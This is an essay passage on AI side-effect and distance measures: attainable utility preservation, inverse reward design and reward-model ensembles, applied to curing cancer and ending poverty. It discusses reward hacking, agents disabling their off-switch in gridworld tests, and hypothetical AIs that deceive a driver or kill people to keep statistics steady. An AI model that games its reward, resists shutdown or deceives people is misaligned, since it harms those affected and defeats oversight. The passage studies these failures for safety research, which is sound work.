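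Turner's idea concerns the size of a change, but it also suggests a way to describe a world state when measuring familiarity. The variables could be how well each person would do at various goals if she tried. Suppose a woman scores 8 out of 10 for seeing her sister, 6 for finding paid work and 9 for practicing her religion. If a new kind of tunnel replaces every road in her town and the three scores stay the same, nothing has become less familiar under this description. If an AI locks her in a comfortable house, her diet and life expectancy may remain normal, but all three scores fall to nearly zero.

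### How much the AI has to know

A commenter objected that this requires the AI to know a lot about human values and the concepts people use. Without that knowledge, an AI would either do nothing or make many mistakes. If researchers taught an AI human values, the commenter wasn't sure what attainable utility would add to its safety. The objection is strong because a measure of distance was supposed to reduce how much anyone has to specify about values.

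Another participant replied that errors do less harm here than in an AI's main objective. The AI would have a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue but must keep roughly as achievable as they were. Maximizing a slightly wrong goal may cause a catastrophe, but preserving people's ability to achieve one probably won't.

Arithmetic supports the reply up to a point. If an auxiliary goal's estimate of how well people could do is off by at most 1 point in any state, then its estimate of the change between two states is off by at most 2 points. But the AI is looking for the easiest way to do its main task, and it may find a plan that exploits a much larger error. If the auxiliary goal measures people's freedom to visit their friends by the number of open roads, the AI can demolish every house in town without changing the measure, as long as it leaves the roads open.

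A commenter also asks whether the AI should preserve what people can achieve or what they believe they can achieve. Preserving beliefs rewards deception. A reply gives the example of a driver about to realize she is heading for a cliff. The realization would lower her estimate of her prospects, so the AI distracts her. Preserving what people can actually achieve avoids this problem, but it has no clear meaning for someone whose goal is to make ghosts happy. Turner agrees that the theory is not yet precise enough to serve as an AI's objective. He also says the method he finds most promising doesn't require the AI to learn human values.

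### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, avoid the need for human values by choosing the auxiliary goals at random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

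Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an idle agent could collect 10 points for one auxiliary goal and 5 for another. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could collect only 4 for the first and still 5 for the second. The penalty is 6, and dividing by 15 gives 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.27 of reward.

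The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is switched off can no longer achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases its ability compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The case for counting gains in people's abilities is less clear, since people usually welcome being able to do more. One reason to record these gains too is Wei Dai's worry that people might gain power faster than they develop morally.

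Turner and his coauthors tested the method in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. They compared the method with variants of it and with relative reachability, which penalizes losing access to states.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
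|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No model for predicting later effects | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
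| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent without a predictive model failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. It had two steps to disable the switch, so it seemed to lose almost nothing by waiting for one. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately was 1, but would have been 250 if the comparison had been with being shut down. The full method instead simulates the results of doing nothing for several steps.

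The default was 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others. But they also expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and counted gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for attainable utility itself.

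### A larger test

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Its cells live or die according to how many living neighbors they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building gray patterns or removing red ones, but its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. This time the method used only one auxiliary goal, which came from a network that had learned to compress random views of the game into a single number.

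The table compares the penalized agent with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns in a static world | higher | 28% |
| The same with more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build gray patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells in a static world | about equal | about 75% |

One arbitrary goal worked surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can help detect the damage. But they could not explain why using more than two auxiliary goals gave poor results, when extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. The agent stopped moving when the penalty was strong enough.

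They also tried a simple physical distance, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. It prevented more side effects than attainable utility in two of the static tasks, although the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure, because the baselines also differed. The physical penalty used the starting state, which suits a changing world badly, while the attainable utility penalty used stepwise inaction. A physical distance from stepwise inaction might have done better.

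The side-effect score in these tests was itself a physical distance, the Wasserstein distance between the green cells at the end and the green cells as they would have been without the agent. The results show that preserving attainable utility can keep an agent from disturbing things, but they can't show that attainable utility is closer to what people care about.

Later work has changed the method or pointed out its limits. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also uses the values of states in imagined situations, but penalizes only harmful effects. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes such measures as limited to relatively simple environments, because they require an agent to observe the state of the world, and advanced agents work in places that nobody can observe completely. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*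 (2026) notes that the method protects the agent's own options. Turner's theory was about what people can achieve, and an action can easily reduce that without reducing the agent's options. For example, if a robot locks a door to which it has the key, its own options hardly change, but the people inside can't leave.

### Disagreement as distance

Steiner argues that models of human preferences diverge in strange states, so another way to account for what people value is to classify a state as unfamiliar when reasonable models of human values disagree about it. A reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* described this as keeping an ensemble of models and checking whether their predictions are incompatible.

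Suppose one model infers people's values from how they say they feel, a second from what they choose when well informed, and a third from how they think a life should go. In the first world state, a treatment prevents all age-related hearing loss, and the models score it 8, 8 and 9. In the second, a drug keeps everyone permanently content whatever happens to them, and the scores are 9, 1 and −5.

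The spread can be the standard deviation of the k scores,

D(w) = √[(1/k) Σ (mᵢ(w) − m̄(w))²],

where mᵢ(w) is the score from model i and m̄(w) is the average. For the hearing treatment, the average is 8.3 and the squared differences add up to 0.67, so D is √(0.67/3), or about 0.5. For the drug, the average is 1.7 and the squared differences add up to 98.7, so D is about 5.7. With a cut-off of 2, only the drug leads to an unfamiliar world. No society has lived under either condition, so a measure based on precedent alone could flag both.

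The scores need a common scale. If the third model added 20 to every score it gave, it would still rank all world states in the same order. But the hearing treatment's scores would become 8, 8 and 29, and its D would rise to 9.9, while the drug's D would stay at 5.7. The hearing treatment would now look more disputed than the drug. One remedy is to choose a reference condition, such as life today, and set every model's score for it to zero. The models' units also have to match, perhaps by scaling each model's scores so that they vary equally over familiar states. So this measure still needs a reference set, though it doesn't use that set to decide directly which states are too far away.

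### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an early demonstration of how disagreement can reveal a new condition. In its example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on a map of dirt and grass. The robot then has to work on a map where 5 percent of the ground is lava, which Alice never considered.

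Instead of taking her reward function literally, the robot treats it as evidence about what she intended. The probability that she would write a particular function, given a particular intention, is proportional to

exp(β · V).

V is how well a robot following the written function would do on the training map, judged by the intended reward. The number β describes how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from what she wrote to what she might have intended. Since the training map has no lava, reward functions that punish, ignore or reward lava would all have led to the same behavior there, so all three remain possible.

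A made-up example with two routes shows how the robot uses this. Each step subtracts 1 point. One route takes four steps and crosses a lava cell, which might be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, so the route scores −14, −4 or 6. The other takes seven steps on dirt and scores −7 whatever the lava is worth. A robot that maximizes the average score chooses the lava route, because −4 is better than −7, while one that plans for the worst case chooses the dirt route to avoid a possible −14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, and got much better results when they took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route.

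Another version of the test resembled combination novelty. The robot had two sensors whose readings always matched on the training map. On the new map, one sensor read some cells as the target while the other read them as grass, a combination of familiar readings that had not occurred in training. Possible reward functions that relied on different sensors assigned these cells different rewards, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

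The cautious robots avoided lava much better than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and could mistake it for the target. Measuring disagreement can't detect differences that an earlier step has removed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to choose where to set the zero point of each reward function. They compared the robot's starting state, the average conditions of the training map, and the full range of routes the robot could take. The average training conditions worked best, probably because the new maps were similar to the training maps.

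They acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava for this reason would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. The possible reward functions differ on the value of each, and the worst case is bad for both. They suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases instead of always avoiding them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develops this idea by having the robot ask questions about batches of new environments and plan cautiously until it has learned enough.

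### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers have tested disagreement on language models too. Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, then use its scores to improve a chatbot. If they optimize for those scores too much, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores for an answer. The simplest is the average. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, and the uncertainty rule computes

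average − λ · variance.

In the earlier example, the worst-case rule gives 8 for the hearing treatment and −5 for the drug. With λ at 0.5, the uncertainty rule gives about 8.2 and −14.8.

A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, while the main ensemble's models had 44 million parameters each. In some runs, a random quarter of the training labels were wrong. The first test generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest combined score. All three rules improved the final result, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were noisy.

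In the second test, Coste and colleagues trained the chatbot on the scores. The cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty for moving away from the original chatbot eliminated it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty twenty times as strong, and the chatbot performed noticeably worse. Using both distance from familiar behavior and disagreement between models therefore worked better than using distance alone.

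Another 2023 study, cited in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), reports a more limited success in its title, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three scoring layers on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. Ensembles can therefore use less compute, but the separate models may not have differed much to begin with.

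Two papers from 2026 continue this work. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, an agent in gridworlds and simulated control tasks discounts its reward where several estimates of an action's value disagree, as measured by their standard deviation. *Pessimism's Paradox* treats disagreement among three reward models, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on a different random resample of the data, as a sign of unfamiliar inputs. It reports that for reasoning models that meet unfamiliar inputs, holding the model closer to its original behavior in early training made later reward hacking worse. Many training methods assume that this makes a model safer when it later learns from new experience. If this result holds up, keeping a model close to familiar behavior during training doesn't ensure that it will be cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

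### Models that are wrong together

Low disagreement is reassuring only if the models would have made different mistakes. Suppose the score from model i is the true value plus a shared error b and an individual error eᵢ. The difference between two models' scores is then

(true value + b + eᵢ) − (true value + b + eⱼ) = eᵢ − eⱼ.

The shared error cancels, so the spread contains no information about it. Adding more models doesn't help, because their average approaches the true value plus b. (If Steiner is right that there are no true values, b is instead the difference from other reasonable models that nobody included.)

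Coste and colleagues' five models were likely to share errors because they started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. The worst-case rule protects against overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate an answer. The wrong labels in the experiment were random, but real people often make the same mistakes. If people who compare answers tend to prefer confident ones, for example, all five models may learn to reward confidence, and the rule would not correct for it.

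Models of human values could fail in the same way. If all three were built from people's reports of happiness, they might each give a score of 10 to the galaxy of computers replaying one happy thought, and there would be no disagreement between them. A crude physical measure would easily flag that galaxy, which is a good reason not to rely on disagreement alone.

Better ensembles would combine models that rest on different evidence and assumptions. Steiner asks anyone with a favorite method of inferring values to explain how it models people, then compare it with reasonable alternatives. "Reasonable" has to exclude some models because, as with "grue", someone can always invent one that matches the others on every past condition but rates the hearing treatment as very bad. If such models counted, the ensemble would disagree about every new state. Steiner thinks an AI should learn how people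 want it to model them, so the choice of models also depends on human values.

Disagreement can also be high in very ordinary conditions. When a father leaves his house to the daughter who nursed him and nothing to her brother, one model may give more weight to his wishes and another to fairness between the children. Families have faced such cases for centuries. The spread measures how disputed a state is, which only partly overlaps with how unfamiliar it is.

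### Unprecedented but strongly endorsed

An advantage of this approach is that a state nobody has experienced can count as close if nearly everyone would want it. No society has had an old population with perfect hearing, but the hearing treatment counts as close because the models' evaluations of it agree. An AI could go ahead with the treatment without anyone having to expand the reference set or find a historical example.

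That permission should depend on how much detail the models have scored. A one-sentence description such as "Nobody loses their hearing with age" is easy to agree about. Suppose the plan also requires an implant that one company can switch off. The model based on how people say they feel might still give the plan an 8, while the score from the model based on informed choices drops to 3 and the score from the model based on how a life should go drops to −2. The spread would then be about 4.1, above the cut-off of 2, so the AI should ask before continuing. A device that its owner controls might make the scores similar again.

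## Curing cancer and ending poverty under each measure

"Curing cancer" could mean that doctors can cure every patient or that nobody gets cancer. In the first case, people would still find lumps and wait for test results, but hardly anyone would die of the disease. "Ending poverty" is also ambiguous. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Governments also draw national lines, which are much higher in rich countries, so a country with nobody below $3 a day may still have many people who can't pay the rent.

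### How much longer people would live without cancer

*Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there were 20.6 million new cancer cases and 9.8 million cancer deaths in 2024. In 2021, cancer caused about 17 percent of all deaths. The age-adjusted yearly death rate per 100,000 ranges from 68.7 in Eastern Africa to 157.5 in Eastern Europe for men, and from 58.6 in South-Central Asia to 108.0 in Melanesia for women.

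A cure would bring these rates close to zero. For women, the drop from the lowest regional rate to zero (58.6) is larger than the difference between the lowest and highest regional rates (49.4). A range test on the cancer death rate therefore puts a cure far outside familiar conditions.

Life expectancy changes much less. Demographers estimate the effect with a cause-deleted life table, which works out how long people would live if one cause of death disappeared and every other risk stayed the same. Write mₓ for the death rate at age x, cₓ for the part of it due to cancer, and lₓ for the number of people still alive on their xth birthday. The calculation has four steps:

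1. Subtract cₓ from mₓ at every age.
2. Follow an imaginary group of newborns through life at these lower rates, using lₓ₊₁ = lₓ · e^(−(mₓ − cₓ)).
3. Compute their average length of life, ½ + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + …)/l₀. The half is there because people die, on average, about halfway between birthdays.
4. Subtract ordinary life expectancy to get the gain.

*The price of curing cancer* applies this kind of table to a hypothetical cure in Germany. Taiwan's interior ministry publishes such a table every year. According to its table for 2023, reported by Taipei Times (2024), people would live 3.46 years longer on average without cancer.

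That may seem little for a disease that caused almost 26 percent of Taiwan's deaths. But most of the people a cure would save are old enough to die of something else before long. Among adults, the risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If cancer causes a share s of deaths at every age, removing it gives each person the risk of someone who is younger by

8 · log₂(1/(1 − s)) years.

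For Taiwan's share, this comes to 3.45 years, almost exactly the official figure, though the match is partly luck because cancer's share of deaths varies a lot with age. For the worldwide share of 17 percent, it comes to about 2.2 years.

*Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calculates, for 185 countries, that removing only the cancer deaths between ages 30 and 69 would raise world life expectancy by 1.16 years. These are about half of all cancer deaths but account for roughly two thirds of the years of life lost to cancer, so removing all cancer deaths might add about 1.8 years.

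Life expectancy already differs between countries by more than this. In the United States it was 79.0 years in 2024, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. *Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates* (Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Spain it was 81.4 for men and 86.5 for women, or about 84 overall. If Americans gained as much from a cure as people in Taiwan, their life expectancy would reach about 82.5, still below Spain's today. With three more years, Spanish women would average 89.5, probably more than women in any country so far. So a range test on life expectancy would pass a cure in most countries and might flag it in the few where people already live longest.

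Between 1980 and 2024, life expectancy in Spain rose by 9.0 years for men and 8.1 for women, with falling cancer mortality contributing only 0.62 and 0.80 of those years. Spaniards have therefore already lived through a change more than twice as large as a cure would bring, although it took 44 years. At the average pace for Spanish men, a gain of 3.46 years takes about 17 years, whereas a powerful AI might achieve it in two years.

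The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of age at death equals the gain in life expectancy, which is 3.46 years in Taiwan. Both equal the area between the old and new survival curves, because removing a cause of death can only raise the share of people alive at each age.

All these gains rest on the assumption that other risks stay fixed. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which applies the method to ten Latin American countries, calls the results a counterfactual exercise rather than a forecast. A heavy smoker who avoids lung cancer still has a higher risk of heart disease, so he will probably gain less than the table implies. The gain also changes over time. For Japanese men it rose from 2.02 years in 1965 to 3.84 in 1995, according to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*. In 1965 removing deaths from stroke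 and related diseases would have added more years than removing cancer, but by 1995 removing cancer would have added the most. Curing cancer can become a larger departure from familiar conditions simply because fewer people die of other causes.

These figures also bear on Arbital's AI, which kills people to keep annual death statistics unchanged. In Taiwan, a sudden cure would cut deaths by about a quarter in its first year. But the people it saves die later, so the yearly number of deaths rises back toward its old level. In a population of constant size and age structure, raising life expectancy from 80 to 83.46 lowers the death rate only from 12.5 to 12.0 per 1,000. The AI's incentive to kill would be strongest right after the cure and would mostly fade within a few decades.

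### Cured patients and people who never fall ill

About one person in five develops cancer, and about one man in nine and one woman in thirteen die of it, so most people already live and die without it. A woman whose tumor disappears at fifty, and who goes back to work and later meets her grandchildren, has a life much like that of a neighbor who was never ill. A measure that checks lives one at a time should therefore rate her life as familiar, though less so if the treatment left her in pain or unable to have children.

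The two versions of the goal differ when the description includes new cases as well as deaths. Women in more developed countries get breast cancer more often than women in less developed ones (54.1 against 33.6 per 100,000) but die of it less often (11.7 against 14.7). That makes about 22 deaths per 100 cases in the more developed countries and 44 in the others. Some of the difference arises because screening finds tumors that would never have killed anyone. Still, a world where doctors can cure every patient would continue the familiar pattern of fewer deaths per case.

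A world with no cancer would fall outside the current range for new cases, because the lowest regional rate is 99.8 per 100,000 for men and 106.0 for women. Cancer starts with errors that ordinary cells accumulate over a person's life. To prevent every case, people would probably need altered bodies or technology that constantly monitors them. I think a description of the world should include the human body as one of its constants, and under such a description either change would be a much greater departure than a good drug.

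The age structure changes in both versions, by an amount that depends on the country. Only 18 percent of cancer deaths in Japan occur between ages 30 and 69, compared with 84 percent in São Tomé and Príncipe. A cure would mostly add retired people in Japan and people of working age in São Tomé and Príncipe. In the simple model where everyone works from 20 to 65, raising the age of death from 80 to 83.46 lowers the number of workers per retired person from 3 to about 2.4. Japan already has a lower ratio, partly because of its low birth rate, so the change would be familiar there but new to many other countries.

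Life expectancies for men and women give a small example of combination novelty. In the years that Llorca and colleagues examined between 1980 and 2024, Spanish women lived between 5.14 and 7.19 years longer than Spanish men. Cancer accounts for 1.65 years of the latest gap, so curing it might shrink the gap to about 3.5 years, well below its recorded range. Curing only some cancers could have the opposite effect. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *New international study shows female reproductive cancers reduce women's survival advantage* reports that eliminating those cancers would widen women's advantage by about 0.8 years on average. Neither change seems likely to unsettle anyone's values, but a designer who includes the gap in the description will still get an alarm.

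### Vaccines, screening and inventions

Existing methods could greatly reduce cancer deaths. Sung and colleagues cite an estimate that 48 percent of these deaths are avoidable, 33 percent through prevention and 15 percent through earlier detection and better access to treatment. Prevention includes reducing smoking, drinking, excess weight and infections that lead to cancer, such as the vaccine-preventable infection that causes cervical cancer. In sub-Saharan Africa, more than 60 percent of cancer deaths are avoidable.

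Yet these familiar methods would produce an unfamiliar death rate. If the 48 percent reduction applied equally to both sexes, the world rate would fall from 106.2 to about 55 per 100,000 for men and from 72.8 to about 38 for women, both below the lowest regional rate today. An AI that had to keep the world rate among women within today's regional range would have to stop its vaccination and screening campaigns after preventing about a fifth of women's cancer deaths. I take this as a strong reason not to use the cancer death rate alone.

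In Spain, the age-adjusted death rate from stomach cancer fell by about four fifths between 1980 and 2024, from 0.46 to 0.10 per 1,000 among men and from 0.26 to 0.05 among women. Hardly anyone outside medicine would call this a break with the past. The death rate from lung cancer among Spanish women rose from 0.09 to 0.20 per 1,000, but this too came from familiar behavior, since it reflects earlier changes in smoking.

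A familiar method can also change daily life more than a new one does. Giving up smoking changes how a person spends her breaks and how she socializes. An injection that protects her lungs might take ten minutes and leave her habits unchanged, even if its chemistry is unfamiliar. If the variables describe habits, quitting may count as the larger departure.

Preventing the other 52 percent of deaths probably requires something that doesn't exist yet. It might be a drug that a nurse gives in a hospital, or an engineered microbe that destroys tumors and spreads from person to person. Either could bring the cancer death rate to zero. If the treatment turns out to cause strokes, doctors can stop giving the drug, but there may be no way to stop the microbe. A description of the end state limited to death rates and life expectancy would miss this difference, which shows up only when the description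 includes self-copying machines and organisms.

### How far the world is from ending poverty

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number of people living on less than $3 a day in 2026 at 811 million. That is about one in ten, the same share as in 2019. The United Nations' *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year, so the count is uncertain by at least several million. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) puts the share at around 60 percent in 1950, though there is little survey data behind the early figures.

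Since 1950, the world extreme poverty rate has ranged from about 60 percent to about 10 percent. Zero is below that range by only a fifth of its width, and it is within the range across individual countries. Mahler describes how rapid growth took some countries from deep poverty to almost none, with China as the best-known case. South Korea went through a similar change. More than half of the extremely poor now live in nine economies. For people in most other countries, a world without extreme poverty would look much like their own country does now.

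The answer depends on where the poverty line is set. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line from $2.15 to $3 a day, which added 125 million people to the count, according to bne IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily* (2025). World Bank (2025) explained that the change followed new price comparisons, surveys and national poverty lines. The change itself made nobody poorer. At $8.30 a day, a line the World Bank also reports, 3.7 billion people are poor, nearly half of humanity.

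A further difficulty is that some national poverty lines move with other people's incomes. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if they have less than 60 percent of their country's median income. If every income doubles, the line doubles too and the same people remain below it. Growth that everyone shares equally therefore can't end this kind of poverty; the gap between low and middle incomes has to narrow. No EU country has come close to zero, and a society without relative poverty would be unprecedented, although several societies have already eliminated poverty by the $3 line.

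How far incomes would have to rise is a separate question from how many people are poor. An early draft of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 countries with 43 percent of the world's poor. In those countries, 13 percent of people lived below the old line of $2.15 a day, and the poverty gap, which is the average shortfall across the whole population with the non-poor counted as zero, was 4 percent of the line. The average poor person therefore fell short by 4/13, or about 31 percent of the line, which is 66 cents a day.

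If each poor person received just enough to reach the poverty line, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new incomes would be the poverty gap times the line, 0.04 × $2.15, or about 9 cents a day per inhabitant. The same rule applies to the gentler plan for the ten people with made-up incomes. The distance is tiny, even though the change would end extreme poverty in those countries.

### Transfers, growth and an AI-run economy

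No government could give each household exactly the amount it lacks, because none knows what each household lives on. Officials predict it from things they can see, such as what a house is made of, so they pay some people too much and miss others. In the later version of the study, Sahoo and colleagues estimate that cash transfers could cut the poverty rate in 23 countries from 12 percent to 1 percent for $170 billion a year. The transfers would cost 5.5 times the resulting reduction in the poverty gap, but 19 percent as much as a universal basic income. Stanford Graduate School of Business puts the cost for the whole world at roughly $318 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of global output.

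Even with this waste, average incomes in the draft's 19 countries would change by only about half a dollar a day. According to the draft, the total is slightly less than the aid rich countries gave in 2023. Neither the method nor the scale would be unfamiliar. But a rate of 1 percent would still leave about 80 million people in extreme poverty worldwide, and the estimates leave out effects on prices and exchange rates.

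The choice of target also affects who gets the money. In principle, the cheapest way to lower the poverty rate is to pay people just below the line and skip the poorest. Sahoo and colleagues have their program minimize the poverty gap instead, so poorer households get at least as much as less poor ones. In practice, this cost no more than targeting the rate directly for the same fall in the rate, partly because the rate is harder for a computer to minimize.

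Growth has the strongest record of reducing poverty. The number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, and the World Bank's *Poverty* page attributes most of the fall to growth in East and South Asia. But growth also raises the incomes of people who aren't poor. Someone whose income is 31 percent below the poverty line needs it to rise by about 44 percent to reach the line. If a country's average income is $8 a day and everyone's income rises by 44 percent, the distribution moves by about $3.50 a day, seven times as far as with transfers, and the very poorest are still below the line.

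On the Wasserstein distance, ending poverty through transfers keeps the world closer to the present than ending it through growth. Mahalanobis distance can be smaller for growth, because incomes, jobs, schooling and health have tended to improve together, while transfers may raise only incomes. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 percent by 2050, and all but ten of them have conflict, corruption or poor economic management. Generous transfers could, in theory, end extreme poverty in one of these countries while its schools and clinics stayed as bad as they are now. The absence of extreme poverty and bad schools and clinics each have precedents, but the combination would be unusual, because countries that ended extreme poverty through growth usually improved their schools and clinics too.

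Past growth is also weak evidence about the countries where extreme poverty remains. Mahler expects the world's extreme poverty rate to rise to about 15 percent by 2050 if countries continue on their present paths. If the baseline is the world without the AI, ending extreme poverty would therefore count as a change of 15 percentage points in 2050, compared with 10 today, even though the resulting world without extreme poverty would be the same.

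In an AI-run economy, machines would do most of the work and everyone would receive a payment above the poverty line, so the headcount would be zero, as with the other two routes. There are no data on such an economy because none exists, but the World Bank's report contains a reason to expect a large difference. Nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their own capacity to work. The report estimates that raising poor workers' earnings to those of comparable workers who aren't poor would cut extreme poverty by nearly half, and that closing gaps in employment would cut it by a fifth. If machines do the work more cheaply, that capacity may lose its value, and a farm laborer's income would then depend on whoever sets the payments.

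Pensioners already live on payments, and mostly live well, but their pensions depend on many workers who pay contributions and who can strike or vote if the government breaks its promises. Where nobody's work is needed, a strike does not hurt the owners of the machines. The description therefore has to include the share of income that comes from work and the number of independent parties that would have to agree before the payments stopped. An AI-run economy is far from anything familiar when these two variables are included, but otherwise looks like a prosperous country with many retired people.

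### The verdicts side by side

The table uses the milder version of each goal. "Depends" means that the answer changes with details the goal itself leaves open.

| Measure | Doctors can cure every cancer patient | Nobody lives on less than $3 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Range test on the world rate | Unfamiliar: even the lowest region is far above zero | Unfamiliar: the rate has never been much below 10 percent |
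| Range test on each country's rate | Unfamiliar: people die of cancer in every country | Familiar: some countries are nearly there |
| Average only (life expectancy or mean income) | Familiar in most countries: a gain of 2 to 4 years | Familiar: transfers or growth give averages that other countries have |
| Wasserstein distance | Close: ages at death shift by 2 to 4 years | Depends: cents with transfers, dollars with growth |
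| Joint test of several variables | Depends: long lives with almost no cancer deaths are a new pair | Depends: new if incomes rise but jobs and schools don't |
| Each life separately | Familiar: most people never get cancer | Familiar: nine in ten people already live above the line |
| Change from inaction | Large: millions fewer deaths in the first year | Large: 10 to 15 percent of the world's people |
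| Strict route test | Depends: vaccines pass, a new technology fails | Depends: growth and transfers pass, an AI-run economy fails |
| End state with lasting capabilities | Depends: a drug passes, a spreading microbe fails | Depends: who controls production and payments |
| What people can still achieve | Close if only losses count | Close if only losses count |
| Disagreement between models of values | Close, as long as patients can refuse | Close: hardly any reasonable model favors hunger |

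For the world poverty rate, the result depends on the cut-off. Zero is 10 percentage points below the lowest recorded rate, so it fails a cut-off of 5 points and passes one of 15. One could treat both goals alike by setting the cut-off as a share of each variable's familiar range. Zero extreme poverty lies 0.2 of a range below the minimum, while zero cancer deaths lie 0.8 of a range below it for men and 1.2 for women. With a cut-off of half a range, ending extreme poverty would pass and curing cancer would fail. The comparison is rough, because the poverty range covers 76 years and the cancer range covers regions in a single year. The choice of cut-off also matters for life expectancy in countries like Spain, and for any penalty on change from inaction.

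For cancer, the choice of variables matters more than the cut-off. A cancer death rate of zero is unfamiliar under any sensible cut-off, while three extra years of life expectancy are familiar under almost any. Someone who wants a cure to count as familiar can therefore describe the world by life expectancy, and someone who wants the opposite result can use the death rate. In my view, the length and content of lives are the better variables, because people's judgments about friendship or fairness never depended on how common cancer is. For poverty, the result similarly depends on whether the population measured is the world or a single country.

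The route taken determines the rows on methods and lasting capabilities, as well as the joint test for poverty, because growth also brings jobs and schools, and payments alone may not. Researchers can reduce some of this uncertainty before anyone acts at full scale. Karlan, Blumenstock and Youssoufou (2026) argue in *End of extreme poverty* that ending extreme poverty would take less money than people tend to think, and that a decisive test should be funded first. A trial in one region would show how large transfers affect prices and work, and it could be stopped if the results were bad. It would provide much less evidence about an AI-run economy, because a region that receives payments from outside doesn't have to produce the wealth that funds them.

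Some versions of each goal pass nearly every measure. For poverty, one such version is a world where nobody lives below $3 a day, after growth or transfers that many separate governments control. It fails only a strict test of the world poverty rate and the penalty on change from inaction. For cancer, one is a gradual spread of prevention and of treatments that a doctor can withdraw and a patient can refuse. The death rate is also an obstacle, but the people who live longer do so in ways that others already have. If some of the treatments are new, they also fail a strict route test, as ether would have.

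A world at the other end has no cancer because an engineered organism lives in every human body, and no relative poverty because one AI-run system pays everyone the same. Life expectancy and mean income might look normal there, and so might a sparse description of each person's life. The other measures, including disagreement between models of values, should show that this world is far from familiar conditions. Nearly every reasonable model rates feeding the hungry as good, but models that weight equality would rate identical incomes differently from models that weight reward for effort, and models that weight independence would rate reliance on a single payer as bad.
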